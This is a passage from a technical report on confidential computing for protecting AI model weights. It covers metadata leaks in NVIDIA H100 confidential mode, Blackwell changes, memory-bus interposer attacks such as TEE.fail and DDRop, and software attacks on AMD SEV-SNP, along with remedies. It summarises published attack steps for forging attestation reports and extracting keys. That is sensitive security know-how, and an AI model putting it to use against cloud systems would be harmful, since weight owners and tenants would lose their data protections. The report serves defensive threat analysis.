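| Unified virtual memory | Setup commands, queue positions, some completion signals | Confirmed leak | Possible weakness, low risk |
| Memory wiping | Wiping commands, completion signals | Confirmed leak | Possible weakness, low risk |
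| CUDA, including weights and prompts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

#### Commands

The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves its header readable. The header shows how many pieces the command takes up. For commands longer than one piece, that number is often enough to identify the command.

A host first has to find the command queue in the virtual machine's memory, and the layout makes this easy. A table lists the addresses of the queue's pages, and its first entry is the table's own address. The host can therefore check each 4,096-byte page until it finds one that starts with its own address. The researchers used the addresses in the table to dump the headers from the hypervisor.

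The pointers that show which command comes next are also unencrypted, and the host can change them. Gu and colleagues warn that the host could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they don't report carrying out such an attack. If this queue uses message counters like those described earlier for the bus, a repeated command should fail its tag check, and the attacker might cause little more than a crash. The researchers advise encrypting the headers and pointers as well as the commands.

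#### Transfer times and faults

The team timed 4,394 small transfers between the driver and the GSP over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because most of that time was the fixed overhead of the request. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that can time transfers could tell large ones from small ones. The team recommends making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

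However, they recorded the times inside the driver, where a real attacker would not be. The host would have to estimate them by watching requests and replies in the shared queue. The driver also makes these transfers for its own housekeeping, separately from the copying of weights through CUDA.

To study faults, the team ran a CUDA program that deliberately made invalid memory accesses. The GPU encrypted its fault reports, but the host could see a pointer move whenever a new report arrived. Faults are rare in normal use, so the pointer reveals little.

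#### Launching work on the GPU

Unified virtual memory lets a program treat main memory and GPU memory as one space while the driver moves data between them. In protected mode, the driver has to set up command queues inside the GPU's protected memory, but it can't write to that memory.

SEC2 solves this by reading a first set of commands from shared memory. These commands are readable but signed, so SEC2 rejects them if anyone has altered them. They set up 16 work channels inside protected memory, each with a fixed instruction to decrypt the next job and run it. From then on, the driver puts encrypted jobs in shared memory and the channels fetch them.

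SEC2's own queue pointers are neither encrypted nor signed. A host could point SEC2 at commands the host wrote, but SEC2 should refuse to run them without a valid signature. The researchers still consider this a partial integrity weakness and recommend encrypting the pointers.

#### Wiping memory

The GPU has to erase freed memory so that the next customer can't recover its contents. The driver sends SEC2 signed wiping commands, which a host can read but not alter. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so its replies are unprotected and a host could forge the signal that a wipe has finished. Gu and colleagues didn't establish that such a forgery would let anyone recover data, and a GPU reset also wipes the memory and deletes the keys.

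The researchers recommend strengthening this channel. Earlier drivers signed wiping commands with a key they also used for other work, but newer drivers have two keys just for wiping. One of these is an encryption key that is still unused, so the researchers guessed that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the commands later.

The team reported all its findings to NVIDIA's product security team. The paper does not record a reply.

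#### CUDA

An owner of weights would most want to know about the CUDA route, because it carries the weights, the prompts and the code that runs on the GPU, but the team could say least about it. Their altered OpenSSL library showed CUDA using the copy engines' keys, which is good evidence that it encrypts bulk data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a later paper on newer GPUs, also describes encrypted transfers of weights and inputs through OpenSSL.

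CUDA must also send smaller items, such as the arguments and launch settings of each GPU program. The researchers explain how NVIDIA ought to protect these but could not determine whether it does.

### How far the findings go

The team wrote in its slides that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". None of the confirmed leaks exposes weights or prompts, but they do show a host what the driver is doing and when. That information could help with a side-channel attack, but leaking it is not itself such an attack.

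The confirmed leaks are the most reliable results because they don't depend on guesses about the firmware. Anyone with an H100, the same driver and control of the hypervisor can dump the same memory and look for the same headers.

"No problem seen" is much weaker. It means that the messages the team intercepted had working encryption and tags. Logging normal traffic in the driver would not reveal, for example, a bug in how the GSP's firmware handles malformed messages. Finding such a bug would require examining the firmware's code or sending it a great many deliberately malformed messages.

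Patents can't reliably fill the gap, since they describe what a company might build. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 signs attestation reports, but according to an NVIDIA presentation, the FSP does. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is right. They note that it makes no difference to users, because the protection depends on both processors. But a reviewer looking for ways to steal the attestation key would want to know which firmware can use it.

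NVIDIA could easily answer several of these questions. The researchers ask it to explain what the 1,042 registers are for and why SEC2 can't encrypt. Publishing the CUDA driver's encryption code would help owners more, though NVIDIA may have commercial reasons not to.

### What changed in Blackwell and later chips

The biggest change concerns NVLink, the connection between GPUs. Hopper's confidential mode at first allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, allows eight GPUs and the four switches between them, but it leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed.

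Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware for NVLink. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, an encrypted link is nearly as fast as an unencrypted one. Software support arrived later than the chips. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode with up to eight GPUs, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month allowed only one B200 per confidential virtual machine. A forum user who tried eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear, but later confirmed that encrypted NVLink worked with driver version 590. NVIDIA's 2026 article *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists support for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs. Multi-GPU support therefore depends on the driver version as well as the chip.

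The August 2025 release, however, could not replace encryption keys during a session on Blackwell or in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode. NVIDIA warned that in Protected PCIe mode an attacker could collect traffic encrypted under one key and try to break it, and that restarting the virtual machine was the only way to get new keys.

Published papers disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100 introduced memory encryption, but the claim was untested because no cloud provider then offered the chip in confidential mode. *CloakLM* describes weights as plaintext in memory on both Hopper and Blackwell, but it also incorrectly describes NVLink as encrypted on both.

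NVIDIA's release notes suggest an explanation. NVIDIA states there that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, encrypts traffic to its "external video memory", but doesn't state this about the B200. This difference fits NVIDIA's threat model, because an attacker can reach memory chips outside the GPU's package far more easily than memory inside it. The B200 probably keeps weights in plaintext, as the H100 does, and the claim about the B100 is probably wrong.

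| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most GPUs in one protected group | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| NVLink between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted, with a recent driver | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Plaintext behind access control | Probably the same | "Protected", method not stated |

The last column is based on NVIDIA's own announcements. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the whole Vera Rubin rack as a single protected domain, and NVIDIA lists the rack as in full production. A model too large for eight GPUs could stay inside one domain. Gu and colleagues tested an H100, so their results can't show whether command headers are still readable on Vera Rubin.

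Blackwell should eventually no longer need bounce buffers. NVIDIA calls it the first GPU capable of "TEE-I/O", in which the GPU reads a virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. For now, programmers must decide item by item what to encrypt before it enters shared memory, and the readable headers show how easily they can miss something. With direct access, command queues could stay in private memory, where the host can't read them.

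The main processor, the GPU and the operating system all have to support this. Gu and colleagues report that driver 590 still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained its first support for the encrypted link in February 2026. The Blackwell benchmark paper of August 2026 still describes bounce buffers. Direct access also adds a risk. A GPU that can read private memory becomes part of the trusted computing base for that memory, so a flaw in the GPU's firmware could expose data that was never sent to the GPU.

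## Laboratory attacks that need physical access

Unlike a data-centre GPU, the main processor keeps its memory outside its package, on removable modules. A TEE encrypts everything it writes to those modules, but since 2025 researchers have used interposers to defeat this protection without breaking the cipher. The keys that guard model weights pass through this memory, as do the keys used for attestation reports on Intel servers.

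### Why server chips have weaker memory encryption

Intel's first TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protected individual programs on PCs. It gave each 64-byte block of memory a version number that changed with every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024), a proposal for a new memory design, writes the encryption like this:

ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(address ‖ version)

Here AES is the cipher with a secret key, ‖ joins two numbers, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. If a program stored the same data twice at the same address, the version number changed, so the ciphertext changed too.

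These version numbers don't all fit on the processor chip, so most of them sit in ordinary memory, where an attacker could restore an old number together with the old data. SGX prevented this with a tree of counters. Each counter protects a group of counters below it, and the top counters stay on the chip. An old block no longer matches the tree, so the processor detects the replay.

The tree takes up memory and time. At 64 bits per 64-byte block, the version numbers alone fill about 125 GB for 1 TB of data. The processor may also have to fetch a counter from each level of the tree before it can use a block. Each extra level multiplies the memory the tree covers by eight, according to Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first published in 2021. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that Intel wanted to go from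 512 MB of protected memory to 1 TB. That is about 2,000 times as much and would have taken four more levels, but Intel's engineers removed the tree instead.

Server chips encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which was designed for disks, or a close relative. The ciphertext depends on the key, the address and the data, with no version number. The encryption is therefore deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. The memory also has no freshness guarantee, because an old ciphertext decrypts as well as a new one.

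Johnson and colleagues stated the consequences for an attacker with access to the hardware:

| Attack on the memory hardware | Early SGX | SGX on servers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Protected | Protected only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once |
| Altering data | Protected | Not protected |
| Replaying old data | Protected | Not protected |

They expected both versions to resist all three attacks if the attacker can use only software. The later confidential virtual machines, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, use the same kind of encryption.

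### How equal ciphertexts reveal a secret

Suppose a program uses a secret eight-bit number and works through it two bits at a time. For each pair of bits, it copies one of four values from a table into the same slot in memory. An attacker watching the memory bus sees these ciphertexts, shortened here to two characters:

| Step | Ciphertext in the slot | Secret bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9f | 10 |
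| 2 | 41 | 01 |
| 3 | 9f | 10 |
| 4 | c2 | 00 |

The attacker can't decrypt anything but can see that steps 1 and 3 used the same bits. That leaves 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible secrets out of 256. If the attacker has also watched the program process known bits, they can match each ciphertext to its pair of bits and read the whole secret, 10011000. With version numbers, all four ciphertexts would be different and would reveal nothing.

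Cryptographers often write "constant-time" code, whose running time and memory accesses don't depend on the secret. Such code doesn't help here, because the values it stores still depend on the secret.

The dictionary works only for data that the attacker can guess. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and 16 one-byte weights have up to 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, so an attacker would struggle to read a model's weights this way. Keys are an easier target because software processes them in small pieces.

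### Earlier attacks on older memory

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues watched the memory bus to find out which addresses a protected program was using. They could do this because the processor doesn't encrypt addresses. Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for an equipment cost of around $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs often argued that such attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

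Two attacks on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory, weakened that argument in autumn 2025. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer that reads memory traffic without changing it. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, it costs less than $1,000 and can extract an SGX attestation key. Intel (2025) describes the method as a dictionary attack like the one above.

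Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that makes two addresses lead to the same physical location in memory, so an attacker can reach protected memory through the second address. The device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Intel's engineers had anticipated duplicate addresses in 2021 and described firmware that looks for them when the server starts, but that check can't find a duplicate that appears later. Intel and AMD had fixed BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, in software, but the researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix Battering RAM.

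### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues in the WireTap group published TEE.fail, which extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They built their interposer for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment.

The equipment could watch only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 for TDX. The attacker therefore also has to control the host's operating system, to place the target data on the right channel and make the processor write it to memory instead of keeping it in its caches. A dishonest cloud operator could realistically have both physical access and this control, but a technician with only physical access would need help.

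The team's main target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key. Each machine has its own, and the key certifies the attestation keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. Intel's software uses it to make elliptic-curve signatures, and each signature needs a fresh secret number, k. The software processes k a few bits at a time with a lookup table, as in the toy example. Someone who learns k for a single signature can calculate the private key d:

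d = (s × k − h) / r

The numbers r and s make up the signature, h comes from the signed message, and the arithmetic is modulo a public number. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation.

The researchers extracted the key from a machine that Intel labelled "UpToDate", meaning it had all its security updates. With it they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any TDX report, including reports for programs running outside a TEE. A weight owner's key server would accept such a report.

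A forged TDX report also undermines GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX, and two applications built on it, a chat interface for a language model and a tool for hosting programming notebooks. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and both applications passed the check while running without any TEE protection. The GPU's signature was genuine, but the check relied on the confidential virtual machine to report correctly which GPU it was using, and the attackers could forge that virtual machine's attestation.

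The AMD result is narrower. The team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running in an SEV-SNP virtual machine. Those keys belonged to a program inside the virtual machine, so stealing them doesn't let an attacker forge AMD attestation reports. AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it doesn't protect against an interposer, which reads the same ciphertext from the bus.

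### DDRop: making writes disappear

Unlike TEE.fail, which exploits deterministic encryption, DDRop exploits the lack of a freshness guarantee. De Meulemeester and colleagues, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, published DDRop in September 2026. Their interposer makes the memory module discard a write and stops the resulting error signal from reaching the processor. The processor later reads the old data as if they were current.

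Suppose a program changes a stored permission from "yes" to "no". An attacker who doesn't know the encryption key can still use the interposer to drop that write, so the program will read "yes" the next time it checks.

The parts for DDRop cost $159 per device when the researchers built ten, excluding labour and the cost of the research. They have published the board designs and software, so other attackers don't have to repeat the research. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice. DDRop runs at the memory's normal speed, and someone can fit it in minutes. The attacker must also control the host's software, but can carry out the rest of the attack without returning to the machine.

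DDRop works on Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. The researchers went furthest with TDX, where they attacked the page tables, which determine the physical memory that each of a virtual machine's addresses leads to. Intel's trusted firmware manages these tables so that the host can't change them. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker starts their own confidential virtual machine on the server and leaves prepared data, encrypted with that machine's key, in a page of memory.
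2. The host asks the firmware to turn this page into a new page table for the attacker's virtual machine.
3. The firmware tries to clear the page by writing empty entries, but the interposer drops the writes.
4. The prepared data remain and decrypt correctly. The processor now treats them as page-table entries, which can point to any physical address.

According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, this works every time. They used it in two ways.

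#### Turning on debug mode

TDX has a debug mode that lets the host read a virtual machine's memory. A flag in the virtual machine's control data normally keeps this mode off. An attacker can overwrite the flag but doesn't have the virtual machine's key, so whatever they write decrypts to random bits, and each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. If the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding within five attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

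The host then copies the victim's memory in readable form and restores the original control data. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status doesn't change. For a virtual machine that handles model weights, the copied memory could include the decryption key and any weights on their way to the GPU.

This attack works only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. An optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a check value to every 64-byte block, as *TME-Box* (2024) describes. The processor calculates this value with the virtual machine's key, so it detects data that an attacker writes with a different key.

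#### Forging the launch measurement

The second attack targets a virtual machine that the attacker owns, so the attacker's data are already encrypted with the right key. The attacker starts the virtual machine with a back door in it, then replaces its launch measurement with that of a trusted program. When the virtual machine requests an attestation report, Intel's firmware issues a valid one containing the false measurement.

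Cryptographic integrity mode doesn't prevent this. In the key release sequence, the signature and nonce would be genuine and the measurement would match the weight owner's record, so the owner's key server would send the key to a loader the attacker wrote.

Unlike in TEE.fail, the attacker doesn't have to steal an attestation key. But each forged report has to come from a machine with an interposer in it, whereas a stolen key works anywhere until Intel revokes its certificate.

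### Should these attacks count?

Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel referred to the 2021 paper and said it would not assign the attacks a CVE entry. It repeated this position in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no fixes for duplicate addresses, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned none for TEE.fail.

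The companies can fairly say they never promised this protection. The 2021 paper includes the table of missing guarantees and warns that the encryption works only where an attacker "can only see the cipher text once". In WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker sees it more than once. Intel's 2025 statement also mentions that the security company Fortanix had reported a possible attack with an interposer that can replay data, almost a year before DDRop.

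But many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator, who has physical access to the machines. The security expert Schneier (2025) wrote in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Some blockchain services even let anyone, anywhere, add a server if it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked one such service, Secret Network, and extracted a key that gave them access to the master key for all its confidential contracts.

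Rob Stubbs, a reader of Schneier's blog, replied that the main benefits of TEEs are protection from malicious software on the same machine and proof of which program is running. In his view, resisting physical tampering needs special measures like those in hardware security modules, the sealed devices that banks and others use to store keys. TEEs do protect against malicious software on the same machine, but attackers can use TEE.fail or DDRop to forge the proof of which program is running.

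The vendors' documents define what Intel and AMD are responsible for, but they don't help a weight owner whose cloud provider employs a dishonest technician. Specialists can also miss the distinction. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from August 2026, states without qualification that the hardware detects replayed memory, which is false when the attacker has an interposer.

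A company may still offer fixes for an attack it considers out of scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD offered fixes for another attack that needs physical access, although it considered that attack outside its threat model too. AMD could fix that flaw with new firmware, but the memory encryption is built into the processor, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change it.

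In 2024, RAND's experts estimated that a professional hacker with $10,000 had at most a 20% chance of penetrating the physical security of hardware. The equipment for these attacks now costs a small fraction of that budget, so the estimate holds only if getting to the machine and controlling its software remain difficult.

### Possible remedies

#### Cryptographic integrity mode

Intel recommends its optional integrity mode against attacks that use duplicate addresses, such as Battering RAM. Fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models support it. The mode also blocks DDRop's debug attack, but not the forged launch measurement. It also doesn't stop TEE.fail, because it leaves the encryption deterministic. An owner of model weights should still ask for it, because it removes the easiest way to read a victim's memory.

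#### Lists of approved chips

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is based on releasing keys only to processors on a known list. This defeats a thief who extracts an attestation key from a machine that isn't on the list. Intel says platform owners can use the certificates they hold to show which machines they control.

The list can't reveal an interposer that an insider later fits to an approved machine, because the chip's identity stays the same.

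#### Location checks

A model owner who rents servers may not know which processor a job will run on. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose checking that the machine is in a particular provider's data centre. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that measures startup software and signs the results. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the client requests a report from the TPM and another from the confidential virtual machine. The client then compares the measurements in the two reports to check that both reports come from the same physical machine.

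An attacker with a stolen Intel key can still forge the TDX report but also needs a matching report from a TPM that the provider has certified. Rezabek and colleagues tested the design on Intel TDX servers in Google Cloud and proved its security in a mathematical model. The design doesn't yet work with AMD SEV-SNP, which measures a virtual machine at launch but lacks the later measurements that the comparison needs.

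The design treats the data centre as a trusted third party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and business than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This is a reasonable argument about the company, but a bribed technician doesn't bear those losses. A location check doesn't detect an attack by such a technician, or two others that De Meulemeester and colleagues mention, in which a government legally compels a provider to give it access or someone plants an interposer before a server is delivered.

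#### New memory encryption

Better hardware could restore the replay protection that server chips gave up. *Secure Scattered Memory* reports replay protection with 10% lower performance than AES-XTS. *SecScale* (2024) proposes a TEE for servers with large protected memories and replay protection. *SecDDR* (2022) secures the connection between processor and memory, but its faster version keeps AES-XTS. That version would probably stop replays but still reveal when a program writes the same data twice, so a replacement has to prevent replays and hide repeated writes.

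These are research designs, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. In the meantime, programmers can add a changing counter to sensitive data before storing them, a measure that a reader quoted on Schneier's blog. The counter takes up half of each 16-byte block, so the data need twice as much memory, which is practical for a few keys but not for 1 TB of weights. The counter also doesn't protect against dropped writes.

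| Remedy | TEE.fail | DDRop, debug mode | DDRop, forged measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic integrity mode | No | Yes | No |
| List of approved chips | Only if the attacked machine is not on the list | Same | Same |
| Location check | Only if the attacked machine is outside the approved data centre | Same | Same |
| Encryption with version numbers and a counter tree | Yes | Yes | Yes |

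### Owning or renting the data centre

A developer that owns its data centre can control who touches the machines. It knows which processors it bought, so it can easily keep a chip list, and it can inspect memory modules on delivery and after repairs. The remaining danger comes mostly from insiders and suppliers. Because DDRop needs both an interposer and control of the host's software, the developer can also ensure that nobody who services the machines can administer them. An attack would then require two people to cooperate, or one of them to work with an outside hacker. Supervising everyone who goes near the hardware, which RAND requires only at SL5, looks worthwhile at lower levels too, now that fitting a device takes minutes.

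For this developer, confidential computing is mainly a second barrier against someone who takes over the host through software. The interposer attacks don't weaken that barrier unless the intruder can also get into the building. Researchers have found other attacks that need only the host's software, and those matter as much to an owner as to a tenant.

A developer that rents servers depends on the provider for all of this. It can ask for cryptographic integrity mode, evidence of location and a list of the processors reserved for its work, and require inspections by contract, but it can't check for itself whether someone has opened a server. The developer should therefore state in its threat model that it trusts the provider's physical security, as Anthropic does in its plans.

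The risk is higher for a model owner who sends encrypted weights to a customer's own servers, which OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest supports. The customer is the person most likely to want a copy and has unlimited time with the machine. A chip list or location check would only confirm that the weights had reached the customer's building. Until processors have stronger memory encryption, owners shouldn't rely on Intel or AMD TEEs to keep weights from a customer they wouldn't trust with them.

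## Laboratory attacks on confidential virtual machines by software alone

AMD and Intel exclude interposer attacks, which need someone inside the data centre, from their threat models. Those models do cover attacks by a hostile hypervisor, because the companies' confidential virtual machines are designed to stop them. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least six software attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, most of them from ETH Zurich.

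### How SEV-SNP keeps the host out

SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory, but encryption doesn't stop the host from rearranging it. The hypervisor maps each virtual machine's addresses to physical pages, so it could swap two pages or put back an old one.

AMD prevents this with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which has an entry for every 4 KB page of memory. The entry records who owns the page and which of the owner's addresses maps to it. Suppose page 700 holds the data at Alice's address 12, and the host redirects that address to page 900. The entry for page 900 doesn't match, so the processor denies access. The RMP also stops the host from writing to Alice's pages, although the host can normally still read the ciphertext.

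The RMP is stored in ordinary memory, so it needs protection too. Its entries for its own pages block the host from writing to those pages.

A small Arm processor on the same chip, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), fills in the reverse map table (RMP) when the server turns on SEV-SNP. The PSP runs firmware signed by AMD, starts confidential virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. For each virtual machine it keeps a guest context page, which holds the launch measurement and a bit that turns on debug mode. The PSP encrypts this page, but only the RMP prevents the host from overwriting the ciphertext.

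If the RMP starts out with the wrong contents, all of these protections fail. *RMPocalypse* (2025) demonstrated this on all three processor generations that support SEV-SNP, Zen 3 to Zen 5. The attack needs only one memory write to the table, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMD released fixes.

### Fabricked

AMD builds its server processors from several small chips and connects them with a network called Infinity Fabric. Its routing rules determine whether an address leads to main memory or to a device. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) used these rules so that the PSP's writes were lost.

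Their attacker controls the hypervisor and the UEFI, the firmware that starts the main processor cores. SEV-SNP treats both as untrusted and doesn't check the UEFI at all. The attack has five steps:

1. The UEFI normally asks the PSP to lock the routing rules, then tells it that startup is complete. The attacker removes both messages, and the server starts with the device rules unlocked.
2. The attacker writes entries of their own into the memory set aside for the RMP.
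3. The attacker adds a rule that sends the RMP's addresses to a part of the network where no device answers.
4. The hypervisor asks the PSP to turn on SEV-SNP. The PSP writes a secure table, and the network discards every write.
5. The attacker restores the old rule. The processor now enforces the attacker's table.

The attacker can't change the rules for main memory, which stay locked throughout. But unlike with requests from the main cores, the network checks the PSP's requests against the device rules first, even requests for main memory. The PSP's firmware does check that the RMP lies in main memory, but it uses an internal map that doesn't include the new rule, so initialisation finishes without an error.

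#### Reading memory and forging reports

With write access to the RMP, the host can unlock a victim's guest context page. It can't decrypt the page, so it overwrites the block containing the debug bit, with the same 50% chance of success per attempt as in DDRop. In 1,006 trials, Schlüter and colleagues needed 1.97 attempts on average, and the mean attack took 1.59 milliseconds. (The longest trial took 21 attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of seeing a trial that long among the 1,006 would be only about one in a thousand, so they may not have been.) After a successful overwrite, the PSP decrypts or changes any page the host chooses. The victim has already passed attestation and doesn't detect the attack.

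To forge an attestation report, the host starts a harmless virtual machine and copies its encrypted measurement. It then starts a malicious one and pastes the measurement into that machine's guest context page. When the malicious machine requests attestation, the PSP signs a report containing the harmless machine's measurement, and a weight owner's key server would accept that report.

Tom's Hardware reported a 100% success rate. The forgery worked every time, and the host can repeat the debug attack until it works. But the team tested only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, on a motherboard that accepts modified firmware. They didn't try rented cloud servers, where a mistake could have ruined the machine and providers restrict firmware changes. Those restrictions stop customers, but not the provider, from carrying out the attack.

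#### AMD's response

The researchers informed AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and attributes it to firmware that failed to check the lock. It says the flaw affects "some Zen 5-based products" but lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well. The score counts a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that decrypts a customer's memory.

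A firmware check on the lock stops Fabricked, as long as the PSP also rebuilds its map afterwards. The researchers couldn't tell whether AMD can correct the order of the routing rules in existing chips or would need a new generation.

### Three more attacks on the same network

#### BreakFAST

Fabricked throws the PSP's writes away. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, sent them to a place where they do damage.

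Infinity Fabric includes a control network through which the chip's components receive their settings. The PSP is allowed to change the security settings there, but the host is not. The attacker starts their own confidential virtual machine and makes the address of one of its pages overlap with the registers of FASTREG, an undocumented component that opens a 1 MB window onto the control network's settings. The attacker then asks the PSP to process that page, for example by moving it. The PSP's first misdirected write positions the window, and the next changes a setting with the PSP's full privileges. Security researchers call this a "confused deputy" attack.

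Giersfeld and colleagues used it to switch off the check that keeps devices such as network cards out of confidential virtual machines. Devices under the host's control could then read and write the protected memory. The team turned on debug mode and forged attestation in 1 to 25 milliseconds. The project's web page, XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), says hypervisor privileges are enough for the attack. AMD (2026) rated the more serious of the two underlying flaws 8.5 and warned that an attacker might be able to run code on the PSP.

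#### Staleus

Processors keep recently used data in caches, so main memory may hold an older version. The hardware normally makes sure that the PSP gets the newest version. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) shows that the hypervisor could turn this off for the PSP by changing a setting.

Suppose a core's cache holds the attacker's value for some address, and the PSP writes the correct value to that address in main memory, bypassing the cache. When the core later writes its cached data back to memory, the attacker's value overwrites the PSP's. The effect is similar to an interposer dropping the PSP's write, but the attacker doesn't have to open the server.

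The team forged the guest context page this way, turned on debug mode and injected code into the victim. They also biased the Linux kernel's random number generator. This could matter for key release, because a loader that uses biased random numbers might generate a key pair the host can guess.

AMD and the researchers disagree about how difficult the attack is. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates it 4.0 and says it depends on a race condition and precise timing. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded every time. AMD's bulletin cites a report with a different title and mostly discusses data lost when the PSP copies a page, so AMD may have assessed an earlier version of the attack, and the published result is probably the better guide to its difficulty.

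#### Mior

XCA's *Mior* (2026) also attacks SEV-SNP during startup. The attacker redirects the PSP's reads and writes to a graphics card's memory. The researchers believe that the PSP checks the values it wrote by reading them back. The card can return those values, so the check passes while part of the real RMP stays uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the debug attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. It also worked with AMD's ciphertext hiding turned on. Mior needs a device attached to the server, but servers that run AI models usually already have several GPUs. The team considers the flaw separate from Fabricked and its fix.

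| Attack | What the attacker controls | Tested on | Fixes from AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and UEFI | Zen 5 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4, Zen 5 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4, Zen 5 | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, UEFI and a device | Zen 5 | PSP firmware, August 2026; full platform package planned for December |

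The dates are for the main server processors. AMD sends the platform packages to server makers, who still have to turn them into updates for their own machines.

### SKYFALL

*SKYFALL*, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, reads data that a confidential virtual machine has left in a cache, without changing the routing.

The cache closest to a processor core has several possible places, called ways, for each piece of data. Checking all of them takes time, so AMD's processors predict the right one using a short hash of the address. Suppose, for simplicity, that the hash were the last two digits. Addresses 4471 and 9871 would have the same hash, and a program that reads its own data at 9871 could briefly receive the data cached from 4471. The processor compares the full addresses a moment later and discards the wrong value, but the value may already have affected the timing of other instructions.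 An attacker measures that timing to work out the value.

AMD had already disclosed such leaks between virtual addresses, the kind that programs use, in July 2025 as Transient Scheduler Attacks and issued mitigations. SKYFALL shows that the processor also hashes physical addresses and addresses internal to the processor, so a program's virtual address can collide with one of those. It also shows that the cleanup is incomplete when the hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, because the processor leaves the part of the machine's saved state that it has already loaded in the cache.

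The team used this method to recover a virtual machine's saved register values and a disk-encryption key. They made the key easier to recover by changing the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker would have to advance the victim in small steps until the key appeared. The team says an existing tool, SEV-Step, can do this. They also recovered decrypted microcode updates and data from System Management Mode, a protected mode for low-level firmware.

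SKYFALL reads secrets but doesn't alter memory or forge attestation. Losing the decryption key this way would still seriously harm an owner of encrypted weights. AMD assigned the attack CVE-2026-40671. According to The Hacker News, AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in November.

### When the attacker starts as another customer

All these attacks assume a hostile host. A dishonest cloud provider could use them, and so might a customer who exploited a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (The Hacker News, November 2026) described how researchers at Terra Security read about 127 GB of a DigitalOcean server's memory from a virtual machine they had rented.

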